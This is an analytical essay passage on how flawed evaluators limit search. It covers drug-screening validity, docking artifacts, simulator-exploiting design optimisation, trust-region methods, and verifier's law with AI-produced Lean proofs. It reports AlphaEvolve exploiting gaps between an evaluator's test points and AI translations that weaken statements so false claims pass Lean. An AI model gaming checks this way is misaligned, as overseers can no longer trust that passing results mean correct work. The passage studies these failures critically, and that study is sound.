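| 0.9 | 7% | 30% | 65% |

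Scannell and Bosley found that a change of 0.1 in the correlation matters more than a tenfold change in throughput over much of the range they studied. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as screening ten times as many candidates, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 helps more than screening a hundred times as many. They suspect most drug researchers would consider a difference of 0.1 too small to notice, but a tenfold increase in throughput a major advance.

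Screening more candidates still helps when the test is good. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting the best one in a million instead of the best one in 10,000 raises precision from 7% to 65%. With a correlation of 0.1, the same hundredfold increase barely improves precision. This is a reason to improve a poor test before speeding it up.

Adding tests only partly substitutes for using a better one. In one of their calculations, a tenth of candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 requires screening 14 candidates for every good one found. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 require screening 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 require 70. Both combinations also have lower precision than the single test.

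A second test can reduce precision if it agrees closely with the first but predicts patient benefit poorly. It helps most when it predicts benefit but has little in common with the first. Agreement between two laboratory tests is therefore weak evidence that either is valid.

### The fall in research productivity

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years. Over part of the same period, the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold, and testing a collection of molecules against a protein became ten times cheaper.

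Scannell and Bosley's calculations show that a modest fall in predictive validity could cancel gains of this size. They hypothesise that such a fall took place. They suggest that the best disease models lead to effective treatments, after which researchers have little reason to keep using those models. Researchers then move to diseases with poor models, which they keep using because nothing better exists. Scannell and Bosley also think the industry relied too much on tests of single proteins, which are easy to run in large numbers but may miss what matters in a whole patient.

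As partial support, they point to the mid-twentieth century, when doctors tested very few compounds but tested them on patients. Results in some people predict results in others well. They also attribute a rise in approvals from about 2012 to better models of particular cancers and of rare genetic diseases. Both examples fit the hypothesis, but neither shows how average validity changed over time.

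In their model, productivity can also fall because good treatments already exist. A new drug has to be better than they are, so fewer candidates count as good, and precision falls even if the tests are as valid as before. A decline in productivity therefore doesn't by itself show that the tests got worse.

Measuring a test's validity directly would help, but it is difficult. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (2022), a later article on the same idea, argues that companies neglect validity partly because they can hardly measure it until projects succeed or fail. Even then the evidence is incomplete, because candidates that failed the early tests never reach patients. Correlations shrink when only the top scorers are compared, so a useful test can look almost worthless.

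### Docking billions of molecules

Molecular docking is a cheaper first test that runs on a computer. A program places a model of a molecule in a pocket on a protein's surface, tries many positions and shapes, and estimates the energy of each fit. Suppliers now list billions of molecules that they can make to order, so chemists can dock a huge library and pay for only a few hundred molecules. Laboratory tests then show which of these bind. These tests measure how well docking predicts binding, which is only the first step towards an effective drug.

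*Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports that docking scores improve roughly in proportion to the logarithm of library size. This pattern held for the 5,000 best molecules in screens against three receptors, as the libraries grew from 100,000 to over a billion molecules. The very best scores improved faster than that because of modelling errors. On inspection, some of the molecules had the wrong electric charges, and for others the program had underestimated the energy needed to strip away surrounding water. In a screen of 1.3 billion molecules against one receptor, nearly all of the top 100 had hydrogen atoms in the wrong places.

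Chemists call molecules that rank highly because of scoring errors "cheaters". The errors are systematic, but so rare that tests on small libraries seldom reveal them. Suppose that one molecule in 100,000 is a cheater, and that every cheater outranks the genuine candidates. A library of a million molecules would then contain ten cheaters, which would take ten of the top 100 places, while a library of a billion would contain 10,000, enough to fill all 100.

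Molecules below the very top of the ranking can still be useful. In earlier screens that Mailhot and colleagues reviewed, the share of tested molecules that worked was highest around the top one in 100,000, and cheaters began to appear among those ranked above the top one in a million. One remedy is therefore to choose molecules from a wider range of ranks. In a simulation, taking 20 molecules from each of five bands, down to the millionth place, cut the share of cheaters from 100% to between 25% and 50% for the larger libraries.

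### Do larger libraries find better molecules?

Larger searches have still produced better results, even though docking scores some molecules too highly. Liu, Mailhot and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening*, docked 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC β-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to break down antibiotics, and tested 1,521 of them. The hit rate, which is the share of tested molecules that blocked the enzyme, was twice as high as in an earlier screen of 99 million molecules, of which 44 were tested. The larger screen also found stronger inhibitors, and hit rates rose steadily with the docking score.

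The earlier screen had a hit rate of 11.4% (five of 44 molecules), compared with 22.4% in the larger screen. Five hits out of 44 is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 24%, so chance could account for the doubling. Liu and colleagues themselves found that hit rates settle only after several hundred tests. However, medchemash's *Virtual screening. Validated* reports that picking only 44 molecules from the larger screen gives a hit rate of 47.7%. The difference between 11.4% and 47.7% is too large to attribute to chance, although the two screens also differed in how chemists chose the molecules.

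Mailhot and colleagues made a more balanced comparison on the same enzyme, using 187 molecules from a search of 13.2 billion and the 187 top-scoring molecules among those tested from the search of 1.7 billion. The larger library provided 27 fairly strong inhibitors and the smaller one 11. The strongest inhibitor from the larger library was almost four times as potent as the strongest from the smaller one.

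These successes depended on further selection by software and chemists as well as on the docking score. In the search of 13.2 billion molecules, 50,165 scored well enough to qualify. Software removed those with poorly matched hydrogen bonds and grouped similar molecules, which left 6,941 representatives. The chemists then excluded molecules too similar to known inhibitors, inspected the rest by eye and ordered 303, of which the supplier made 241.

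The researchers had also ruled out every molecule without a negative charge, because AmpC binds almost exclusively to negatively charged molecules. In the previous screen, most of the few top-scoring molecules without such a charge had scored well because of errors in the docking program. The evaluator in these experiments was therefore a docking program combined with chemists who knew the enzyme unusually well.

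The evidence from a second protein is weaker. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* (Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas et al., 2026) compared libraries of 7 million and 2.6 billion molecules. The best molecule from the larger library bound at least 14 times as strongly as the best from the smaller one, and only the larger library provided molecules that measurably affected the receptor's activity. But the overall hit rate was about 17% in both screens (6 of 34 and 49 of 290).

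Testing 290 molecules instead of 34 also makes an exceptional find more likely, whatever the library. Ten of the 290 (about 3%) had a binding constant of 1 micromolar or less (lower values mean stronger binding), as did at least one of the 34 (also about 3%). The two screens also used different structures of the receptor. Rachman and colleagues describe docking scores as very weakly correlated with affinities and hit rates, although hit rates did rise with the score.

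### Rescoring with independent methods

If cheaters score well because of flaws in one scoring method, a second method with different flaws may expose them. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) tested this idea on AmpC. According to Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), the researchers first rescored the tested molecules from the screen of 1.7 billion with FACTS, which calculates the effect of water differently. When the two scores were plotted against each other, most of the real inhibitors clustered together. Of the 268 molecules outside the cluster, 262 had shown no activity in the laboratory.

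The researchers then tested 128 high-scoring molecules that nobody had tested before. FACTS flagged 39 of them as likely to have misleadingly high scores, and none of these detectably blocked the enzyme. Of the other 89, 51 (57%) blocked it. Without FACTS to filter out the flagged molecules, the hit rate would have been 40%.

This is strong evidence that FACTS identified real errors, because the laboratory tested both flagged and unflagged molecules. But 38 unflagged molecules failed, so FACTS did not find every error. On nine other targets, it flagged between 7% and 19% of the top-scoring molecules. It flagged no strong binders for six of those targets, and wrongly flagged one strong binder for each of the other three.

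A slower method is not necessarily a better check. A more demanding treatment of water, called GBMV, caught at most 24 cheaters and wrongly flagged nine real inhibitors. A much more detailed simulation of binding energy caught 37 and flagged no confirmed inhibitors. In Scannell and Bosley's model, the second score must predict binding, and its errors must differ from those of the first. The nine language-model judges that Kohli studied did not meet the second condition, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

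The second score must also be accurate for the protein being studied. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) compared docking with Boltz-2 and AlphaFold 3, two AI models that predict how proteins and molecules fit together. The comparison used 1,293 high-ranking molecules with known laboratory results against the enzyme AmpC. Docking scored a real inhibitor above an inactive molecule 76.5% of the time, compared with 68.1% for Boltz-2 and 60.5% for AlphaFold 3. The models' scores might still be useful in combination with docking if their errors are different, but neither model would be a good replacement for docking on this enzyme.

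Training on laboratory measurements can make such a model much more useful. *Adapting Boltz-2 with limited experimental activity data improves early enrichment* (2026) adjusted Boltz-2 with a limited number of measurements for each protein. The original model ranked the candidates, and the adjusted one rescored the top 5,000. The average number of active molecules among the final 100 rose from 10.75 to 34.75 per protein. Scoring every candidate with the adjusted model gave 34.38, so the better evaluator was needed only near the top of the ranking. Because the candidates were the same throughout, the scoring had been the limit.

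Rescoring may become less effective as libraries grow. Fewer molecules get misleadingly high scores from both docking and rescoring than from docking alone, but a large enough library will contain some. The AmpC researchers expect that a library of trillions of molecules could include hundreds of thousands with misleadingly high scores.

### Stopping the search early

Docking every molecule in such a library is impractical, so Mailhot and colleagues developed ChemSTEP, which docks only a small part of it. ChemSTEP first docks a random sample and selects up to 100 high-scoring molecules that differ as much as possible from one another. It then finds the undocked molecules most similar to these, docks about a million of them, and selects another 100 high scorers to guide the next round. In the library of 13.2 billion molecules, it found about half of the high scorers after docking 0.03% of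 the molecules, and 92% after docking 0.5%.

Stopping early did not lower the hit rate, and it raised the rate for strong inhibitors. Across 100 runs, ChemSTEP reached the strongest inhibitor in round five on average, when it had found only about half of the high-scoring molecules. Mailhot and colleagues suggest that molecules with many high-scoring relatives are easier for the search to reach and more likely to be potent.

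Early stopping favoured molecules from well-populated chemical families, which added information that the docking score did not contain. Every molecule still had to pass the same score threshold, whether the search found it early or late. One possible reason for the higher hit rate is that a high score is more believable when many similar molecules also score well, although related molecules can also share a systematic error.

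The 100 runs started from different random samples, but they all drew on the same 241 laboratory results for a single enzyme, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent experiments would. The strongest inhibitors also tended to share one chemical group, so the advantage of stopping early could depend on how common that group is in the library.

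## How does engineering design cope with inaccurate simulations?

Engineers who want a better wing or car body usually search for one using a computer simulation, an evaluator that takes little compute but is imperfect. Its errors, like those of other evaluators made of code, are normally systematic, so a search can exploit them. The best engineering remedy is to run a more accurate simulation at intervals and use its results to set how far the search may go before the next check.

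### Why engineers search with cheap simulations

Building and testing every candidate would take far too long, so engineers usually save physical tests for a few nearly finished designs. Detailed simulations are slow too. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) includes 103 aerodynamic design tasks and reports how long one evaluation takes with physics simulations and with learned surrogates, which are models trained on simulation results to predict the outcome for new shapes.

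| Design | Learned surrogate | Physics simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Aerofoil (wing cross-section) | 0.001 CPU seconds | 0.5 CPU seconds |
| Swept wing near the speed of sound | 0.14 CPU seconds | 0.8 GPU hours |
| Passenger car | 0.02 CPU hours | 90 CPU hours |
| Delta wing | 0.1 GPU seconds | 450 CPU hours |

Searches for a low-drag car design took roughly 1,000 to 10,000 evaluations. A search with 5,000 evaluations would take one processor core about 51 years with the physics simulation and four days with the surrogate model.

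### Optimising for too few conditions

A search can go wrong even when the simulation is accurate, if the score leaves out something that matters. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) tried to improve an aerofoil he had designed by traditional methods for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. The aircraft needed low drag across lift coefficients from 1.0 to 1.5 (lift relative to wing area and air speed).

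Drela first minimised drag at a single lift coefficient, 1.25. With 40 adjustable shape parameters, the optimiser cut drag at that point by 13%. But as the number of parameters increased, the range of lift coefficients over which the new aerofoil beat the original shrank almost to zero. Drela judged the optimised aerofoils considerably worse in practice than the original.

The cause was a small bump on the surface. At low speeds, air tends to separate from a wing and reattach further back, leaving a bubble of slow air that adds drag. The optimiser had placed the bump exactly where it filled the bubble. But the bubble moves when the lift changes, and the bump then made the flow worse than a smooth surface would have.

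When Drela scored the aerofoil at two lift coefficients, the optimiser produced two bumps, and the result was still worse than the original in practice. With six lift coefficients, it produced six bumps. This aerofoil was slightly better than the original over the lower part of the range, but would have been hard to build.

The same thing happened with a standard aerofoil for faster aircraft. Optimising it at 0.74 times the speed of sound reduced drag at that speed by 37% but increased drag considerably at lower speeds. Scoring it at four speeds improved it over a broader range, with much milder bumps.

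Drela tested these aerofoils by running the same simulation at conditions the optimiser had not used, not by building them, so errors in the simulation cannot explain why the gains disappeared between the chosen conditions. The systematic error was in the score, which used drag at a few conditions to represent drag over the whole range.

Drela's remedy is to increase the number of operating conditions in proportion to the number of shape parameters. More parameters let the optimiser exploit finer details of the flow, and sampling the conditions more closely leaves fewer gaps between them where performance can get worse. This takes a lot of computation, because the work of scoring a design grows with the number of conditions. Designers can instead use fewer parameters or limit the curvature of the surface, but they may then miss a much better design.

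Extra conditions don't reveal every missing requirement. Drela originally fixed the faster aerofoil's thickness at only one place, and the optimiser cut drag by 40% partly by thinning the structure around that place. He replaced that rule with a measure of how much the wing would strain under load. Drela concluded that optimisation still involves trial and error, but designers now revise the problem statement instead of the shape.

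### Designs that exploit simulator errors

Other searches exploit mistakes in the simulation itself. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who use evolutionary search. In one, Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop aircraft when they land on a carrier. The search found near-perfect solutions almost at once. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, and the program sometimes recorded it as zero. The simulation then calculated no stress on the aircraft or pilot.

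In another case, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots to move across a floor. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells. The search found robots with so few cells that their lowest parts sank into the floor between steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing those parts upwards, which gave the robots extra energy, and they vibrated rapidly along the ground. The researchers fixed the problem by raising the minimum size, increasing the damping at the floor and changing how the simulator chose its time step.

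Fixing one error in a simulation can reveal another. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model that the physicists had tested carefully. The search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected the model, the search found arrangements that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

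These cases show that a search can find errors that experts had overlooked, but not how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 surprising stories from 90 submissions, and many of those don't involve simulator errors. Fixing the simulator also worked in some cases. After the researcher corrected flaws in simulated physics that virtual creatures had exploited, the creatures evolved realistic ways of moving.

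### Trust-region model management

Engineers can measure the errors of a fast, approximate simulation as the search proceeds, instead of trying to find them all beforehand. In the late 1990s, Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues adapted an established optimisation method for this purpose in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*. Let f(x) be the accurate model's score for design x, and c(x) the fast model's. Lower scores are better, as with drag. Each round of the search has five steps.

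1. Run the accurate model on the current design, x₀, to find its score and gradient. The gradient is how fast the score changes with each design parameter.
2. Correct the cheap model so that it has the same score and gradient at x₀. One way is to calculate the ratio β(x) = f(x)/c(x) and its gradient at x₀, and extend it from there as a straight line, β₀(x). The corrected model is a(x) = β₀(x)·c(x).
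3. Search for the design with the lowest a(x) within a distance δ of x₀. This is the trust region.
4. Run the accurate model on that design, and move there only if the accurate score has improved.
5. Divide the actual improvement by the improvement that the corrected model predicted. Typically, the region shrinks if the result is below 0.1, grows if it is above 0.75, and otherwise stays about the same.

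Suppose a design has one parameter, x, which is currently 0. The accurate model gives a drag of 20, falling by 2 per unit of x. The cheap model gives 10 + x, so its drag is half as large and rises when it should fall. At x = 0 the ratio β is 2 and its slope is −0.4, so the corrected model is

a(x) = (2 − 0.4x)(10 + x) = 20 − 2x − 0.4x².

This starts at 20 and falls at the correct rate. If δ is 1, the best design in the region is x = 1, with a predicted drag of 17.6. If the accurate model then gives 18.5, the actual improvement is 1.5, compared with a predicted improvement of 2.4. The ratio of actual to predicted improvement is 0.63, so the search moves to x = 1 and keeps the region the same size.

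The method works because the corrected model matches the accurate model's score and gradient at x₀. Close to x₀, halving the distance roughly halves the predicted improvement but quarters the corrected model's error. So unless the gradient at x₀ is zero, a small enough region contains a step that improves the accurate score.

The convergence theorem guarantees that, from any starting design, the search reaches designs where the accurate model's gradient is as close to zero as desired. It assumes that the accurate score changes smoothly and has a lower limit, and that the curvature of the corrected models stays bounded. For each step, the corrected model must also predict at least a fixed fraction of the largest improvement that a straight-line forecast gives within the region. The proof covers problems without constraints.

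A design with zero gradient is usually a local optimum, which is better than similar designs but may be worse than a very different one. The theorem also doesn't limit the number of accurate runs. If the less accurate model is useless, the search may need an accurate run at every small step, as it would without that model.

### Savings in practice

*First-Order Model Management with Variable-Fidelity Physics Applied to Multi-Element Airfoil Optimization* (Alexandrov, Nielsen and colleagues, 2000) tested the method on a two-part aerofoil, adjusting its angle to the air and the height of its flap to minimise drag. The accurate model included air friction and took about 21 minutes per run, while the simpler model ignored friction and took 23 seconds. The researchers expected this to be close to a worst case, because the simpler model predicted less drag for design changes where the accurate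 model predicted more.

| Method | Accurate runs | Accurate gradient calculations | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model only | 14 | 13 | About 12 hours |
| Trust-region management | 3 | 3 | About 2.4 hours |

The managed search found the accurate model's optimum, where drag was about 13% lower than at the start, in a fifth of the time. The first correction alone reversed the less accurate model's misleading trend. Earlier tests, in which the less accurate model was a coarser version of the same simulation, had needed about two-thirds fewer runs of the accurate model. But the problem was very small, with only two design parameters, and the researchers wanted larger tests before drawing firm conclusions.

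The managed search used the fast model for 19 of its 22 flow calculations, but that model's errors did not limit the final design. When a better evaluator keeps correcting the search, the best evaluator used sets the limit, and the fast one mainly affects how long the search takes. The accurate model redirected this search while it was running, much as developers redirect training by collecting new preference data. Chemists who rescore docked molecules with an independent method instead filter the results of a finished search. If the engineers had used the accurate model only at the end, they would have learned that the fast model's optimum was poor, but not where to find a better one.

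### Learned surrogates

Learned surrogates make design searches much faster, but they can be badly wrong about shapes unlike those in their training data. Fazliani and colleagues searched for the aerofoil with the highest ratio of lift to drag using NeuralFoil, a neural network trained on results from the aerofoil program XFOIL. Without constraints, the search produced meaningless shapes with predicted ratios of 400 to 700. They therefore limited the shape and required NeuralFoil's confidence estimate to stay above 0.9.

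With these limits, four different optimisers, followed by the same local refinement, arrived at almost identical aerofoils. NeuralFoil predicted a ratio of about 360 for them, and XFOIL gave about 327, 9% lower. The agreement between the optimisers shows that the error was systematic, but it may not have affected the choice of aerofoil if it inflated the predicted ratios of all the good candidates equally. Optimising directly with XFOIL would show how much worse, if at all, the surrogate made the final design, although XFOIL also only approximates real air flow.

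The surrogate did much better on Drela's six-condition problem. For the best four designs, its drag predictions were within 0.5% of XFOIL's, and both evaluators ranked the designs in the same order. Fazliani and colleagues used 18 shape parameters, far fewer than the 90 Drela needed, and limited how wavy the surface could be, a constraint similar to one of Drela's remedies. They attribute the larger error in the first task partly to dividing lift by drag, which magnifies small errors, and partly to the search ending at the edge of NeuralFoil's high-confidence region.

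*Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a confidence limit by optimising a glider's wing together with its flight path. The optimiser had to keep NeuralFoil confident under the conditions the glider would meet. When this requirement was removed from a short-landing task, the predicted cost (the quantity being minimised) fell by another 17%. But the wing's upper and lower surfaces crossed each other, and XFOIL could not produce a result for 92% of the conditions near the flight path. With the requirement, XFOIL's results differed from NeuralFoil's by a median of only 3.5%.

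The restricted search still produced large gains. In a gliding task, the average distance calculated from XFOIL's results rose from 24 to 60 metres.

Better training data can also make a surrogate more reliable for the designs a search considers. *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026) compares a surrogate trained on simulations of 500 random, often physically unrealistic shapes with one trained on simulations of 500 realistic variations on the starting design. Along the path of the search, agreement with the detailed simulation (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.33 for the first surrogate and 0.96 for the second. The second also led to a better design.

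### Where the engineering remedy fails

Trust-region management needs gradients from the accurate model, or at least good estimates of them. Many simulation programs don't calculate gradients, and estimating them by changing one parameter at a time takes many extra runs. March and Willcox later developed a version that doesn't need the accurate model's gradients. The standard theorem also doesn't apply to choices that can't vary smoothly, such as the number of engines.

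The search may also stop at a local optimum. In one of Fazliani and colleagues' tasks, designing an aircraft whose body merges into its wings, three of four optimisers settled on designs that scored about 5% below the best known one. These three reached the higher score when the researchers started them from a better design. The evaluator was the same in both cases, so it was the search that had limited the scores. A trust-region method could stop at the worse design too, because its guarantee covers only the gradient.

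The method also cannot correct an error that the accurate model shares. If Drela had used it to minimise drag at one lift coefficient, he would have arrived at an aerofoil with the same bump, but with less computation.

The method cannot work without an accurate evaluator, which the ShapeBench car task lacked. The surrogate's makers had trained it on 12,000 simulations run under a restricted software licence, and ShapeBench had no simulator for new shapes. All four optimisers reached a predicted drag coefficient of about 0.065, whereas modern cars are typically around 0.25 to 0.3. They had pushed 13 of the 20 shape parameters to the limits of their allowed ranges, and the rear of the car drooped almost to the ground.

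When Fazliani and colleagues narrowed the allowed ranges, the optimisers pushed even more parameters to their limits. They had a similar problem when they minimised the total drag of the merged-wing aircraft. The surrogate predicted a drag coefficient of 0.003 to 0.004, compared with 0.027 for a reference design. Ruling out very short, wide shapes raised the prediction to 0.006 to 0.007, but the surrogate still predicted almost no drag from the shape and surface of the body, which is impossible for a real aircraft. A detailed simulator for that aircraft could provide the missing corrections. For the car, the researchers could only judge from its appearance and the extreme parameter values that the surrogate was probably wrong.

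## Does AI advance furthest where answers can be checked?

A simulation can only approximate how air flows around a new car, but a computer can check a mathematical proof exactly. If errors in evaluation hold AI back, it should advance faster in mathematics than in fields where checking is slow or unreliable. Jason Wei's "verifier's law" predicts this, and events in 2026 mostly support it. But AI has also improved quickly at some work that only people or laboratories can judge, and even an exact checker can certify a proof of the wrong statement.

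### Verifier's law

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku can take an hour to fill in and a minute to check. Other tasks are much harder to check than to solve. Anyone can invent a diet in a moment, but finding out whether it improves people's health takes years.

According to Wei's law, how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to the task's verifiability, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. A task is verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions:

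1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check correlates closely with the quality of the solution.
5. The check ranks solutions by quality instead of only passing or failing them.

Preparation can make a task easier to check. A competition problem becomes trivial to mark once someone has written an answer key, and a good test suite does the same for many programming tasks.

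The law is hard to refute as Wei words it. Any failure could mean that the task was impossible, and nobody has a scale of verifiability for testing whether the relationship is proportional. A testable version is that when skilled people find two tasks equally hard and developers work on them equally, AI improves faster on the one that is easier to check. Evidence against it would be AI improving just as fast on work that takes people a long time to judge, or easily checked problems staying unsolved after years of effort. Wei also expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

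Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved most of them. But Wei also notes that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular. The evidence therefore includes few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with the easy ones.

Wei calls the fourth condition "low noise", which suggests random error, but the definition also covers systematic error. As with fidelity, the correlation has to hold among the outputs the search reaches.

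### Searching against a scoring program

Wei's leading example is AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that improves programs by repeatedly rewriting the best ones. One of its tasks was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A candidate program outputs a position and an angle for each small hexagon. The evaluator rejects the arrangement if any small hexagons overlap or stick out of the outer one, and otherwise scores it by the size of the outer hexagon.

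Georgiev and colleagues often used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that themselves search for good constructions. Each program runs for a fixed time and gets the score of the best construction it finds. A single slow, expensive call to the language model can then lead to millions of quick evaluations. This works only if the evaluator is fast and can run without supervision, which are Wei's second and third conditions.

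Wei points out that overfitting, usually a problem in machine learning, does no harm here. A program that produces a valid arrangement of 11 hexagons succeeds even if it is useless for every other packing problem. Overfitting to a flaw in the evaluator can still be harmful, however, because the arrangement may then be invalid.

AlphaEvolve did this when it exploited the gaps between an evaluator's test points. Suppose an evaluator has to check that a function f is never negative, and tests it at points a distance h apart, starting at zero. The function

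f(x) = −sin²(πx/h)

is zero at every one of them and negative everywhere else, so it passes. Using more points doesn't close the loophole, since a function that oscillates faster will pass the new test.

A stricter test can close this loophole. If the slope of f is never steeper than L, then f is never more than Lh/2 below its value at the nearest test point. An evaluator that requires f to be at least Lh/2 at every test point therefore accepts only functions that are never negative. It also rejects some valid functions, but a search can usually work around false rejections. Georgiev and colleagues also found loopholes in evaluators that relied on a cheap language model's answers, which no simple inequality can close.

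### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In Lean, a statement is a type, which describes a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes such a pair and swaps its two parts. Lean checks this proof by confirming that the function turns any proof of "A and B" into a proof of "B and A".

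For a longer proof, the author first writes the definitions and the statement of the theorem. The proof can call automated procedures that search for routine steps. Lean expands everything into one complete object, and a small program called the kernel checks each part of it against a fixed set of logical rules. The kernel accepts the proof only if the object has exactly the type the theorem describes. Nobody has to trust the author or the automated procedures, because the kernel rejects the object if either makes a mistake. Reviewers still have to check which axioms the proof uses, since Lean lets authors assume a statement without proving it.

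A checker that never accepts a wrong proof removes the ceiling on precision, the share of accepted proofs that are correct. For hard theorems, that ceiling would otherwise be very low. If one attempted proof in a million were correct, a checker that accepted every correct proof and one in a thousand wrong ones would accept about a thousand wrong proofs for each correct one.

Lean does not meet Wei's fifth condition, however. The kernel rejects a proof with one small gap just as it rejects nonsense, so its verdict on a complete proof doesn't show how close the proof was to being correct. Dividing the proof into smaller steps and checking each one separately can give more feedback.

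### The proofs of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. Quanta Magazine called it the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. Rapid progress followed. In October OpenAI released 372 results, which Aaronson (2026) describes as huge in *The Mathocalypse*. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models in November to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

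Later that month Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables they also differ only in plus and minus signs. A computer can find the determinant of an n × n table with a number of additions and multiplications that grows like a power of n. The conjecture is that no such method exists for the permanent.

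According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof establishes that the permanent needs at least about

exp( c·(log n)^(4/3) )

operations, where c is a constant. Any power n^k equals exp(k·log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n, so the requirement outgrows every power of n. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which gives a weaker bound but also proves the conjecture. Both proofs come with Lean versions, which Aaronson says certify them well beyond the standard that journals normally demand.

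One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find solutions even slightly better than those of a standard approximation method. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. This proof also has a Lean certificate.

These results strongly support the law's prediction for mathematics, but they are weaker evidence that the proof checker caused the progress. Aaronson notes that only some of the 372 results had Lean certificates, so the models apparently produced others without a complete formal check. Mathematics also has a large literature to learn from, and AI companies have put much effort into famous problems.

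The failures are less visible than the successes. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems in the summer of 2026, it said each had cost under $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as confirming that the company had tried other major problems and failed. Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate to compare with other fields.

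Easy checking is not enough for AI to advance far. Alperen Keles, who writes about software verification, gives the example of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Multiplying the proposed factors together checks the answer almost at once, but a wrong answer gives no clue about how to improve it. Keles therefore thinks that AI needs "verifiable progress", meaning feedback that distinguishes better attempts from worse ones. He understates how much faster the best known methods are than trial and error, but training a model on right and wrong factorisations would still be a very poor way to teach it factoring.

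### Proofs about software

Exact checking has also spread to ordinary software. Programmers often look for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see if it crashes. Even a long run covers only a tiny share of the possible inputs, since the number of different 64-megabyte files has more than 150 million digits.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that replaced such samples with proofs. Software converted existing fuzzing tests for 123 open-source libraries into formal statements, and Claude proved that the compiled test programs could not crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026),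 reports that the size limit was 64 megabytes and that the proofs were about 180 million lines long. The proofs use Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

This is good evidence for the law, because the researchers made a task easier to check and AI then did it on a scale that had been impractical for people. Experts used to take years to write proofs like these. But the guarantee covers only the stated property, so a library proven never to crash can still return the wrong answer.

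### The statement and the intention

A checked proof establishes that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms, but not that the theorem means what its author intended. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of models that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave a model a deliberately false claim, that if 3^x = 5 then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. In its translation, the model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became a theorem that Lean would accept.

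AI-written formal statements often pass automatic checks without meaning what they were supposed to mean. Tolmach and Klaus report that an AI agent wrote Lean versions of graduate-level statements that compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time, so roughly a third of those that compiled meant something else. AI-written descriptions of real software had a similar problem. They were almost always grammatically correct but scored only about 46% for agreement with the actual code. One description of a program called Etcd passed every check, but it was essentially the textbook version of the algorithm and had little to do with how Etcd works.

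These errors are systematic, since rerunning the checker gives the same result. They also create a loophole for any process that rewards finished proofs, because weakening a statement is usually easier than proving the original.

People can close the gap by reading the definitions and the statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof. This is fairly easy for a famous conjecture, which many experts can state precisely, but harder for software. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* explains that when the company used Claude to verify a cryptographic protocol, most of the human work went into the statements and definitions. A full protocol can require people to review a thousand lines of Lean, but the company found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

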